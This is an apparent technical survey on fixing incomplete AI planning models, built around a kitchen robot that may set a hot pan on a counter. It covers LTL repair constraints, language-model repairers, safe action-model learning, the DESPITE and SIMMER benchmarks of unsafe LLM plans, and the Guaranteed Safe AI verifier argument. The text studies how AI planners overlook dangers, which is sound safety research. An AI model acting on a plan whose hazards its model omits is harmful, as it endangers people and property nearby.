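A finite list of bad plans cannot cover every way to burn the counter, because the robot could put the pan down and pick it up again any number of times, and each variation is another plan. In *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, Sheng and Bercher (2026) replace the lists with patterns in linear temporal logic, the notation that model checkers use for safety properties. Their patterns describe sequences of actions rather than sequences of states.

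One of their examples concerns a robot that stacks blocks:

G(pick → X(¬pick U drop))

G means "always", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The formula requires that after each pick the robot drops what it holds, and that it doesn't pick again before then. Sheng and Bercher make this a *universal* constraint, which every plan of the repaired model must satisfy.

In the kitchen task with the cold pan, the user could require that put-down-pan(hot-pan, counter) never appears in a plan. This rules out both edits about the burner, since each still allows a plan that puts the hot pan on the counter. One rule therefore has the same effect as listing every bad plan of this form. The user must still know about the danger, but doesn't have to find a plan that causes it.

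Checking a repair against a rule is harder than replaying a list of plans. Sheng and Bercher work out how hard it is to decide whether a limited number of edits can satisfy constraints of each type:

| Constraint | Explicit list of action sequences | Patterns with a length limit | Patterns of any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence that fits must be a plan | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| No sequence that fits may be a plan | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
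| At least one plan must fit | NP | NP | PSPACE |
| All plans must fit | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |

Each problem is complete for the class shown, meaning it is among the hardest in that class. Σ₂ᵖ, which is one level above NP, appears in the table because a short pattern can stand for exponentially many sequences, so even checking a proposed repair involves searching for a counterexample. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take a very long time.

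Every entry in the last row is PSPACE because the program must show that no plan breaks the rule, which is as hard as planning itself. Such repairs may still be feasible in practice, since classical planning is also PSPACE-complete and planners solve many useful tasks. But the results are theoretical, and Sheng and Bercher leave open how well a working program would do.

### Language models as repairers

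The hitting-set method doesn't use the meaning of names, so it doesn't favor heatproof(?s) over burner-on. A language model can guess from the word "unlock" that an action probably needs a key, and from the names "put-down-pan" and "heatproof" that the two are related.

In August 2026 Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher measured how much example plans help language models repair a domain. They gave 12 of the 15 domains with random errors to 15 models, nearly all with openly available weights. One prompt contained only the faulty domain, and the other added the good and bad plans. They compared the proposed edits with the edits that would undo the planted errors, and counted how many *tests* each repair satisfied, where a test is one example plan that should work or fail.

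| Method | F1 for the edits | Tests satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting sets, with the plans | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, domain only | 0.87 | 82% |
| GLM 5.2, with the plans | 0.82 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the plans | 0.82 | 92% |

For these results, the language models were set to reason at length. GLM 5.2 found far more of the right edits than the hitting-set method, without seeing any examples. At default settings and without the plans, the best language model from 2025 scored 0.53, and the best from 2026 scored 0.85.

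The plans did not improve the best F1. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that many long plans are difficult to reason about at once and can exceed the amount of text a language model can handle. Some models returned unusable answers or reached their text limits when given the plans.

Most of the tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro failed were in one domain, Thoughtful, where it satisfied only one of 17 (6 percent). Its average over all 12 domains was 92 percent, so it satisfied nearly all the tests in the other 11. Good plans in Thoughtful have 135 actions on average, and one wrong condition on a common action can make every plan fail. A modeller can easily check whether this has happened by replaying the plans in a validator.

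The two approaches complement each other. In the kitchen, hitting sets would narrow the options to three edits that agree with the examples, and a language model would almost certainly choose the heatproof condition from these. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend this combination but have not yet built it.

Language models may do worse in ordinary use than on the benchmark. The benchmark is public and consists of well-known competition domains, so the models may have remembered the correct versions. The researchers also left out the Mprime domain because its names are deliberately misleading. Few real domains have misleading names, but a specialised factory might use abbreviations or part numbers that are just as unhelpful.

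The planted errors also differ from those a language model makes itself. A random deletion leaves the rest of a finished planning model intact. If heatproof(?s) is deleted from put-down-pan, the unused predicate remains as a clue. If a language model left heat out entirely when writing the kitchen domain, there would be no such clue, and it might miss the omission again when rereading the file. Language models detected errors poorly on Text2World, which suggests that this is a real concern, although newer models may do better. In a fairer test, language models would repair domains that they had written from descriptions, including ones with missing predicates.

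### Proposing conditions before anything goes wrong

A language model can use general knowledge to suggest conditions and steps before the robot moves. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) built a system that first runs a classical planner. If the planner finds a plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks it for violations of common sense. If it finds none, Claude looks for gaps in the planning model.

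Reviewing successful plans makes sense because permissive omissions are most likely to show up there. In one task, a robot had to fetch a beer from the fridge, open it and put it on the table. Two planners returned seven-step plans that left the fridge open, since the goal didn't require them to close it. The language model added a step to close it. Bachner and Gamliel also found that the planners closed the fridge themselves when a closed fridge was an optional goal with a small reward.

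In the second task the robot had to heat soup, but Bachner and Gamliel had removed the action that starts the microwave. The planner reported that the task was unsolvable. The language model correctly identified the missing action, which could not have been restored by editing existing preconditions and effects. It also suggested a plan that Bachner and Gamliel call complete and correct. But in that plan the robot turns on the microwave while its door is still open and closes the door at the end, so the language model overlooked an obvious precondition of the action it had supplied.

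Each demonstration covers a single case, so they don't show how often the suggestions would be right. The review step also corrects and stores the plan but leaves the planning model unchanged, so the next task that involves the fridge can have the same problem.

Suggested conditions could still be useful for safety. A language model might propose that the surface under a pan must be heatproof, stable and dry. A program can then discard any condition that would block a known good plan, and a person can review the rest. It can be reasonable to accept some unnecessary conditions, because they make the robot less capable but a missing condition may lead to a fire.

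### Where repair from examples stops

Apart from such guesses, repair depends on evidence of failure. Somebody has to supply the bad plan or state the rule that it breaks. Bercher and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Sreedharan and Katz that reduces this burden. The system starts with an *optimistic* model, which accepts every plan that works and possibly some that fail. A planner generates a varied set of plans, a simulator runs them, and the system makes the model stricter after each failure. This method suits permissive omissions, but the simulator must include the danger that the model omits.

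Most repair methods also keep the list of predicates fixed. Suppose the kitchen model has no heatproof predicate, and the user supplies the bad plan, which puts the hot pan on the counter, and the good plan, which puts it on the trivet. In both plans, the robot is holding the pan, the surface is clear and the burner is already off. No remaining predicate distinguishes the counter from the trivet, so no edits can allow one action and block the other. Lin and colleagues' algorithm never stops here. A modeller who set a time limit could take the lack of an answer as a hint that a predicate is missing or a plan is mislabelled.

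If the user had supplied only the good plan with the burner turned off last, the program would have returned one of the two edits about the burner, and the repaired model would have fit both examples.

Bercher and colleagues mention an exception, a 2024 system by Chen and colleagues that uses a language model to work out why a plan failed and can create new objects and predicates. The system changes only preconditions, and it still needs a failed plan to start from.

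Even when every predicate is present, a rule can be impossible to express. The correct condition for put-down-pan is "the surface is heatproof or the pan is cold", but an edit can only add a condition that must always hold. Suppose the user gives the bad plan and, for the same task, a harmless five-action plan: turn off the burner, move the cold pan to the counter, then move the hot pan to the trivet. When the robot is about to put a pan on the counter, the only relevant difference between the two plans is whether that pan is hot. Put-down-pan would therefore have to forbid hot pans, but this would also stop the robot from putting the hot pan on the trivet, so no set of edits fits both plans.

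The restriction on parameters prevents the correct repair in the fire blanket example. Suppose the robot sets the pan on the trivet and then fails to fetch the blanket, and the user marks fetch-blanket as the failing step. The correct repair is for put-down-pan to make the blanket unreachable when the surface is the trivet. But put-down-pan has parameters only for a pan and a surface, so the program cannot add an effect on the blanket. It could instead let the robot fetch the blanket only while the burner is on. That edit blocks the bad plan if the burner was already off, and the program would accept it unless a good plan had the robot fetch the blanket with the burner off.

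## Planning with a model known to be incomplete

A modeller who cannot complete a planning model can mark the doubtful parts for the planner, or have the planner treat every untested condition as necessary. Both approaches can be used before any plan has failed. Other methods start with a model that is probably wrong and correct it using people's complaints or failures during execution.

### Listing what might be missing

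Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let the modeller give each action *possible* preconditions, add effects and delete effects alongside the certain ones. A *completion* is one way of deciding which possible items are real, so K possible items give 2ᴷ completions. The *robustness* of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal:

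R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), over all completions Dᵢ in which π succeeds

The modeller can state how likely each item is to be real. Items without a stated likelihood count as 50 percent likely. If every item is 50 percent likely, robustness is the share of completions in which the plan works.

Suppose the kitchen trivet is still wet from washing. The modeller suspects that the gripper will not release a pan on a wet surface, so dry(?s) is a possible precondition of put-down-pan. They also suspect that a pan on the trivet blocks the fire blanket, so reachable(blanket) is a possible delete effect. The goal is to have the pan on the trivet, the burner off and the blanket within reach. The usual plan has three actions, and the robot can also wipe the trivet first.

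| Needs a dry surface? | Blocks the blanket? | Usual plan | Usual plan after wiping the trivet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Yes | No | Fails, robot still holds the pan | Succeeds |
| No | Yes | Fails, blanket out of reach | Fails, blanket out of reach |
| Yes | Yes | Fails, robot still holds the pan | Fails, blanket out of reach |

The usual plan works in one of the four completions, and wiping the trivet raises this to two. A planner that only minimises the number of actions would never wipe the trivet. If the modeller thinks the pan is 90 percent likely to block the blanket, the two plans' chances of success fall to 5 and 10 percent.

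These probabilities describe what the modeller doesn't know, not chance. If the gripper cannot release a pan on a wet surface, it will fail on every attempt. Nguyen and colleagues therefore turn each possible item into a hidden fact that never changes. They then search for robust plans with a probabilistic planner, which looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a chosen probability.

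The modeller can attach a possible effect to a particular use of an action, such as setting the pan on the trivet. This lets the modeller express the problem with the fire blanket, which Lin and colleagues' repair program could not express.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that if an action's preconditions do not hold, the state stays as it was and the plan continues. This suits a gripper that fails to open, but the assumption needs care when an omission from the model is dangerous. Suppose the modeller lists heatproof(?s) as a possible precondition for setting a hot pan on a surface. In completions where the precondition is real, setting the pan on a counter that isn't heatproof counts as a harmless failed attempt, so a planner could include that attempt and then try another surface. To make the planner avoid the damage, the modeller would have to list intact(counter) as a possible delete effect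 and include it in the goal.

The method covers any missing precondition or effect that somebody suspects and the model has a predicate for. A robustness of 1 means that the plan works in every completion of the model that the list allows, but the list may be incomplete.

### Allowing only what has worked

An action in a written PDDL model needs only the conditions that the modeller lists. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, reverse this default. Their method takes records of successful plans, with the complete state before and after each action. It assumes that an action requires everything that was the same in all the states where somebody took it, including facts that were always false. It lists as effects only the changes that the records show:

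learned preconditions of a = the intersection of all recorded states s before a

learned effects of a = the union of all recorded changes s′ ∖ s

An action that appears in no record is not available to the planner.

Under the method's assumptions, any plan that is valid in the learned model also works in reality. The real preconditions held every time somebody took the action, so the learned preconditions include all of them. The learned effects might omit a fact that the action really makes true, if that fact was already true in every recorded use. This omission makes no difference, because the fact is then also a learned precondition, so it is true whenever the planner uses the action and stays true afterwards.

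The method works without examples of failure. Stern and Juba had in mind applications such as tiny robots that deliver drugs inside the body, where a failed plan may leave no chance to try another. However, the planner may find no plan even when one exists. For example, if the burner was off in every record of the robot setting down a pan, the learned model requires the burner to be off for that action. One successful record with the burner on removes this condition.

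Stern and Juba also calculate how many records are enough for the planner to solve all but a fraction ε of new tasks, with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ (2 ln d) × |A| / ε × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of state variables, and d is the largest number of values a variable can have. The kitchen with one pan has 7 actions and 14 yes-or-no facts. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 2,150 records are enough. This worst-case figure concerns only how often the planner finds a plan. The safety guarantee holds for any number of records.

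*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extended the method to action schemas, so a record about one truck also provides evidence about other trucks. In twelve competition domains, its program learned the correct model from at most two records.

The guarantee assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, that its effects do not depend on conditions, and that the records show the complete state. It also assumes that preconditions are lists of facts, each required to be true or required to be false. Juba and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for video games, or for warehouses designed for robots.

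A kitchen can easily violate these assumptions. Suppose the robot successfully puts a hot pan on the trivet in one record and a cold pan on the laminate counter in another. The two pans differ in temperature and only one surface is heatproof, so the learner drops both conditions and allows a hot pan on the laminate. The correct rule, "the surface is heatproof or the pan is cold", needs an "or", which a plain list of conditions can't express. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues have since worked on safe learning with conditional effects. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a system that learns such effects through exploration, which Stern and Juba rule out because an exploratory action might fail.

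A missing predicate also undermines the guarantee, but less so in the 2017 version, which learns separately about each combination of action and objects. If the records show pans only on the trivet, the robot isn't allowed to put one on the counter, even if the records contain no facts about heat. The 2021 version generalises from the trivet to all surfaces, so without a heatproof predicate in the records, it treats the counter the same way. It needs far fewer records, but loses some of the protection that the 2017 version provided by accident.

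*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) contrasts safe models with *complete* ones. A complete model always allows some plan if the true model does, but it may also allow plans that fail. A written model whose only fault is missing preconditions is complete in this sense, by the earlier proof.

### Learning which side effects people mind

A record that a plan succeeded is misleading if the plan also caused harm that nobody recorded. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) surveys harms of this kind. For example, a self-driving car that minimises travel time may drive fast through a puddle and soak pedestrians, because its model has no penalty for splashing them.

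The survey describes a method by the same three researchers for an agent that initially knows nothing about its side effects. The agent receives feedback as penalties that reflect how severe each side effect is, learns to predict them, and makes a new plan that minimises them. The assigned task still takes priority, so the new plan can be worse at the task than the best plan by at most a fixed amount, called the *slack*.

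In the kitchen task with a cold pan on the trivet, the harmless plan takes two more actions than the one that burns the counter. After the user has penalised the burn, the robot chooses the harmless plan if it has a slack of two actions. With a slack of one, it burns the counter again, even though it has learned that the user objects. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm.

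The method can handle an effect that the model lacks, because the agent receives the penalty even if it cannot observe the damage. But the agent must observe the conditions that lead to the damage. Without a heatproof predicate, the robot can learn to avoid only this particular counter. The feedback can also be expensive, late or biased.

A person can sometimes change the agent's surroundings instead. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) studies small changes that reduce the harm without stopping the agent from completing its task. In the kitchen, the user could lay a heatproof mat over the counter. The mat protects the counter even if the model omits heat, but the user has to know about the danger.

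### Revising the model after a failure

*LODGE* (Kienle, Arenz and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator to correct a planning model during planning. A language model writes the actions and proposes a plan. For each step, the system checks the preconditions in the simulator, runs the robot's skill, and compares the facts that changed with the effects listed in the planning model. If they differ, the language model looks for the cause and suggests a correction.

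This comparison can reveal a missing effect even if the action succeeds. In one example, the detailed steps for picking up an object also leave a drawer open. The drawer is not a parameter of the pick-up action, so the language model has to add one before it can list the open drawer as an effect. The same kind of change would repair the fire blanket example. GPT-4o mini struggled with these corrections.

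On household tasks, the planning models that GPT-4.1 mini wrote with this system averaged 0.8 precondition errors and 0.2 effect errors per task. Those written with Guan and colleagues' procedure, without the human corrections, averaged 7.3 and 1.3. The system solved 13 of 24 household tasks and 20 of 21 logistics tasks. It solved only 15 of the logistics tasks when the language model also received suggestions from a classical planner. Kienle and colleagues warn that such a planner can exploit flaws in the planning model that a language model would not.

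The simulator can check only predicates that somebody has already connected to it. If the language model invents a new predicate, such as heatproof, the system has no program to test whether it holds and relies on the language model to use it correctly.

A failure often has several possible explanations, as the two repairs involving the lit burner showed. In *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (October 2026), Hwang and Won tested a controller that keeps every correction that fits the evidence. They simulated 24 two-stage devices, in which each stage works only under certain combinations of four on-off settings. The controller started with the same simple guess at the rule for every stage. After six observations per stage, GPT-6 Astra proposed a corrected rule for each stage, and 16 of the 48 rules were right.

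For each job, the controller can try a *route*, which is a choice of settings for both stages. It can also pay for a test first, or use a backup that always finishes the job at a cost of 8. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two stages work, according to the rules that still fit, and c₁ and c₂ the costs of running them. The expected cost of a route is:

L = c₁ + p₁c₂ + 8(1 − p₁p₂)

In one recorded case, the backup initially had the lowest expected cost, at 8. A test costing 1 had a 27.8 percent chance of a positive result, which would reduce the expected cost of the best route to 3.41. The expected cost after the test was therefore 0.278 × 3.41 + 0.722 × 8, or 6.72. The expected saving of 1.28 exceeded the cost of the test, so the test was worth running. The result was positive, and the job cost 4.25 in total.

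Over 1,536 separate jobs, relying on GPT-6 Astra's rules alone cost 9,227 units. The cost fell to 9,030 when the controller gave each of those rules half the weight and divided the rest among all the rules that fit, though this change lowered the cost on eight devices and raised it on nine. Adding tests at 0.25 units each reduced the total to 8,323. When resetting the device and setting up each test also counted toward the cost, the controller ran no tests for separate jobs.

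The results changed when the controller worked through the jobs in sequence and learned from each one. Without tests, giving all the rules equal weight cost 7,960 units, compared with 8,500 for giving half the weight to GPT-6 Astra's rules. Trusting the proposed repair also made its errors harder to discover, because the controller that did so used the backup more often and saw fewer outcomes. Its ordinary work exposed 16 of GPT-6 Astra's 32 wrong rules, compared with 30 for the controller with equal weights.

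The experiment assumes that the correct rule is among the candidates and depends only on the four known settings. If a fifth setting mattered, the same combination of those four might work once and fail later. No candidate would then fit the observations, which would at least suggest that the vocabulary was too small.

### When the first failure is the harm

Learning from failure can't prevent the first failure, which may be the very harm that people wanted to avoid. If a robot burns a kitchen counter, correcting its model can protect other kitchens whose robots share that model, but it can't undo the damage to the first. This objection is strongest for rare, severe harms such as house fires.

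Hwang and Won's approach can be adapted to show when an experiment is worth the risk. Suppose a trial costs 1, the backup costs 8, and a failed trial also does harm worth h. If the trial works with probability p, it is cheaper on average than the backup when:

1 + (1 − p)(8 + h) < 8

The harm must be below 62 when p = 0.9 and below 6 when p = 0.5. A controller that knew h would avoid dangerous trials, but a controller facing a hazard that nobody suspects would in effect use h = 0.

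*Simulation* can expose a plan's first failure before the plan is run in a real kitchen, as in Kienle and colleagues' system. But a simulator can contain the same mistake as the model, as happened with the transceiver on Earth Observing One.

*Reversible trials* limit the damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish reversible side effects, such as marks on a wall that can be painted over, from irreversible ones, such as a broken vase. But the robot may have to judge reversibility with the same incomplete model. In the kitchen model, putting a hot pan on the counter and picking it up again restores the original state, so the action looks reversible even if the heat damages the counter. A tester could try the pan on a spare piece of laminate, but only if they already suspect that heat matters.

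Stopping to revise the plan can also be dangerous. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, give the example of a pavement robot whose simplified model ignores the chance of sliding into the street. If it slides, it has to replan in traffic. Their system uses a fuller model wherever such unsafe states are fairly likely, so the robot has a plan ready. For this to work, the fuller model must include the danger, and a person must have marked the states where replanning is unsafe.

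Some facts can be checked without a trial. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) presents BlackSwan, a procedure for agents that act through software. Before an action that changes anything, a language model predicts the effect, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and investigates each one with read-only queries. For example, an agent splitting a dinner bill might check the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled. If it suspected that somebody on the list didn't attend, it would look for such a message.

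The agent completed 84.7 percent of the harder tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, compared with 69.8 percent for the best competing method. In a test without extended reasoning, it completed 81.6 percent of tasks when it wrote down its suspicions before investigating, and 72.7 percent when it formed them along the way.

BlackSwan lets an agent act if its only remaining suspicions are ones it cannot settle without acting. This is reasonable for a possible network error, but it would also let the agent put a hot pan on an unfamiliar surface, which could damage the surface. A stricter rule could require the agent to refer unresolved suspicions to a person when the possible harm is severe.

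*Asking a person* can compensate for a missing predicate. Someone standing in the kitchen can answer "May I put this hot pan on the counter?" even if the model contains nothing about heat. A robot could ask before using each action with particular objects for the first time. That takes seven questions in the one-pan kitchen, but the logistics problem has 45 million loading actions, which are too many to ask about. Asking once per schema is manageable, but permission to "set pans down on surfaces" would again fail to distinguish hot pans from cold ones. Even asking about each action separately could mislead the robot if the user approves the counter while the pan is cold.

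### Whether a language model could list the missing conditions

Somebody has to suspect a gap before it can be marked in an annotated model, and a language model could easily suggest possible gaps. A mistaken suggestion would do less damage in an annotated model than in an ordinary one, because an unnecessary precondition can block a good plan, whereas an unnecessary *possible* precondition only lowers the plan's score. Long lists are still a problem, since 20 possible items already give over a million completions of the model.

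*Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (2024) describes GPT-4 and similar models as reliable at identifying what must be true before an action. In the *ProRAC* (2025) experiments, however, language models sometimes overlooked the indirect effects of actions or invented preconditions that made a possible action look impossible. In an experiment by Bachner and Gamliel, adding a few preconditions from a language model made classical planners much faster, but speed doesn't show whether a list of preconditions includes the ones that matter for safety.

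*Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test, using the system mentioned earlier that can create new predicates. The test used nine faulty models of kitchen tasks. Seven lacked one crucial precondition, and the other two lacked two. In one model, the action for pouring didn't require the target to be a container, so the robot poured milk onto a sandwich. GPT-4 received a description of the mess, listed possible causes and proposed a precondition. It then judged whether the existing predicates could express that precondition, and added a new predicate if they couldn't.

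The robot eventually completed its task in all five runs for seven of the nine models. It succeeded in four of five runs when the model lacked the container condition, and in three of five when the model also lacked a temperature condition. In the failed runs, GPT-4 had identified the right condition in words but wrongly decided that the existing predicates could express it.

These results are promising for missing predicates, but the test was easier than working in a real kitchen. GPT-4 also wrote the descriptions of the failures, and its instructions included the unmet conditions. The simulated environment recorded which objects could hold liquid, so the system could copy those values to its new predicate. Chen and colleagues also assume that the planning model lists every effect. Most importantly for safety, a run counted as a success even if the robot spilt the milk before reaching the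 goal.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving a language model the same nine files before the robot acts and asking it for possible preconditions of every action. They could then count how many of the removed conditions it lists and how many unnecessary ones it adds.

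## From an omission to an unsafe agent

An omission causes harm only if the planner returns a plan that depends on the omission, a robot or software agent carries out the plan, and nobody steps in before the damage is done. In the kitchen example, the model lacks heatproof(?s), so the planner returns the three-action plan, the robot puts the hot pan on the laminate counter, and the counter scorches.

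Somebody could break this chain at any point, starting with a review of the file. Bachner and Gamliel used a prompt with no domain-specific hints to ask the language model to go through all objects and actions, check whether the robot could satisfy each precondition, and list anything missing. In the soup task, the model found the missing action and a missing precondition, that the microwave must be on before the robot waits for it to finish. But checking whether the robot can satisfy each precondition mostly finds restrictive omissions. To find permissive ones, a reviewer has to ask what each action could damage once its preconditions hold.

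If reviewers miss the omission, a hard constraint like those Fan and colleagues use, such as a rule about hot pans, can still rule out the plan.

The executor, the program that turns a plan's steps into movements or commands, runs next. If it uses sensors to check the listed preconditions, it will detect no problem, since the robot is holding the pan and the counter is clear. A separate safety layer with its own rule about heat could block the step, much as the flight software on Earth Observing One could override the planner. Finally, a person might see the pan and lift it before the laminate blisters.

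These barriers help less when they miss the same hazards. Suppose a review, a set of constraints and a safety layer each miss 20 percent of hazards. If they miss them independently, only 0.8 percent get past all three, but if all three were based on the same list of hazards, they miss the same ones and 20 percent get past.

### Plans made without the danger conditions

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do with a planning model that describes a scene correctly but omits its dangers. Their benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 robot tasks derived from datasets of household chores, a database of social norms, and records of injuries treated in US emergency departments.

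Each task has two versions. The full version includes a number d, which starts at 0 and counts the dangers that a plan triggers. Some actions carry a danger condition c and an increment δ, and d changes at step i as follows:

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δ, if the action is a dangerous one and c holds in the state before it

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁, otherwise

A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and d is still 0 at the end. The language models receive the basic version, which omits d and all the danger conditions but keeps facts such as child_near(table), from which a reader could work out the danger.

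In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. The robot can move to the table and place the knife on it, or it can move to the table, open a drawer, put the knife inside and close the drawer. Placing the knife on the table has the danger condition child_near(table), so the first plan ends with d = 1 and the second with d = 0. The basic version lacks this condition. Both plans are valid in it and the first is two actions shorter, so the omission is unsafe in the sense defined earlier.

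Zhang and colleagues report three main measures. *Feasibility* is the share of plans that reach the goal, and *safety* is the share that reach it without triggering a danger. *Safety intention* also covers plans that don't work. To measure it, a program changes the state before each step so that the step's preconditions hold, then applies the step's effects and checks whether any danger follows. A language model therefore gets credit for trying to put the knife in the drawer even if its plan doesn't work.

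| Language model | Plans that reach the goal | Plans that reach the goal but are dangerous | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 18.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 28.3% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 99.3% | 43.0% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 30.9% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 0.5% | 41.4% |

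The best planner of the 23 language models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4 percent of tasks, but it produced dangerous plans on about 28 percent. These figures come from 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven language models had found difficult, so the rates over the whole benchmark would probably be lower. Zhang and colleagues ran the tests in November 2025. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the table, and the results don't show how today's models would perform.

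The share of safe plans was close to feasibility multiplied by safety intention. For GPT-5, these were 99.5 and 81.4 percent, and their product, 81 percent, matches the share it achieved. Among the 18 open models, feasibility ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent, while safety intention stayed between 38 and 57 percent. Larger open models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

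Some dangers were harder to infer than others. On the difficult tasks, GPT-5 planned safely in 87 percent of cases with physical dangers but only 64 percent of those with social ones, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service. On the full benchmark, at least one of the seven panel models produced an unsafe plan for 74 percent of tasks that endangered surrounding objects or the environment, compared with 65 percent of tasks that endangered a person. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to side effects on things outside the task, the same difficulty as with the fire blanket. Adding between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 tasks reduced the share of safe plans by an average of 19 percentage points.

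Zhang and colleagues did not test systems that combine a language model with a classical planner, but one can infer what a classical planner would do with the basic version. No precondition or goal in it refers to danger, so the planner would treat child_near(table) like any other fact, as with purple(pan). A planner that minimises the number of actions will return the dangerous plan whenever it is shorter than every safe one. In a typical DESPITE task, the plan has about five actions and the safe alternative takes one more, so such a planner would probably return dangerous plans more often than the best language models did. It would return a safe plan when that was shorter, but only because of its length.

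The fault would be in the file, not the search. When Zhang and colleagues gave classical planners the full version, including the danger conditions, the planners produced a safe reference plan for every task.

### Latent failures in the kitchen

DESPITE checks each plan against danger conditions attached to particular actions. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tracked how hazards spread through a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. GPT-5.4 drafted the definitions and people corrected them. Six language models then planned 100 cooking tasks, averaging about 27 actions each, and a program ran every plan.

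Lu and colleagues separate *immediate failures*, which break a precondition, from *latent failures*, which break no precondition and give no signal when they happen. For example, a robot slices raw chicken, cooks it, and then prepares salad on the same unwashed board. Every action succeeds, but the salad is contaminated. This failure is also *irreversible*, because no later action can decontaminate the salad.

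The latent failures were of three kinds, each resembling a kind of omission. The most common was *state propagation*, in which a property spreads by contact, as bacteria do from chicken to salad. In a planning model, this would be a missing indirect effect. *Implicit precondition ignorance* means skipping a step that recipes take for granted, such as washing a dirty eggshell before cracking the egg. *Post-goal neglect* means leaving the oven on or the fridge open after serving the food. A modeller could prevent this by adding facts to the goal.

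Depending on the language model, between 29 and 56 percent of plans had at least one latent failure, and between 20 and 45 percent had an irreversible one. Even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced only 17 plans out of 100 with no failures.

Lu and colleagues then varied the method, using GPT-5.4. In the table, lower numbers are better.

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
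|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Tracks the state before each step | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Checks for hazards before each step | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Does both | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Receives feedback from the simulator after each step (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 |

In the last row, feedback after each step almost eliminated immediate failures, but latent failures nearly doubled. Lu and colleagues explain that the simulator gave no signal for a latent failure, and that every extra action during replanning was another chance to cause one. An agent that replans only when a step fails would have the same weakness with an incomplete planning model, because no step fails when it puts the hot pan on the counter.

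Tracking the state more carefully did not reduce latent failures either. Checking for hazards halved them, but the full prompt mentioned raw protein, unwashed hands and shared cutting boards, so whoever wrote it had already identified the main dangers. GPT-5.4 also ran at a higher reasoning effort with the full prompt than with the ordinary one, which may explain part of the improvement.

Both benchmarks test plans written by language models, not planning models. They show that language models often overlook dangers when they plan, and the same language models probably overlook some when writing preconditions and effects. But neither benchmark measures how often a generated planning model leads to harm.

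SIMMER includes one method, LLM+P, in which a language model translates the task into PDDL and a classical planner searches for the plan. The planner failed on all 100 tasks. Lu and colleagues say the translation couldn't capture the kitchen's implicit constraints, but missing constraints usually make a task easier to solve. Syntax errors, missing initial facts or a search that ran out of time would explain the result better. Whatever the cause, the planner returned no plans that could be unsafe, so the result is little evidence about permissive omissions.

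### The argument for guarantees from world models

Some researchers hope to use explicit models of the world as a general way to make AI systems safe, a programme that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in a 2024 position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A later defence of the paper, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes three components. A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. Before an output can take effect, a *verifier* must prove that, according to the world model, the output meets the specification or that the probability of a breach stays below some limit.

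Let W(π) be the set of outcomes that could really follow from a plan π, M(π) the set that the world model allows, and S the set that the specification accepts. Without probabilities, the argument has four premises:

1. The model allows everything that could really happen: W(π) ⊆ M(π).
2. People would in fact regard every outcome in S as safe.
3. The verifier has proved that the model allows only accepted outcomes: M(π) ⊆ S.
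4. The agent carries out π and does nothing else.

Premises 1 and 3 imply that W(π) ⊆ S, so the specification accepts the real outcome. With premises 2 and 4, this implies that the agent is safe in practice. The reasoning is valid, and it doesn't require the world model to be complete or exact.

An omission can make premise 1 false. In the faulty kitchen model, the three-action plan has one possible outcome, a hot pan on an undamaged counter. If the real counter is laminate, the pan scorches it, and M(π) doesn't contain that outcome. The verifier's proof of premise 3 is still correct, just as a plan validator's verdict is correct for the files it receives, but the conclusion no longer follows.

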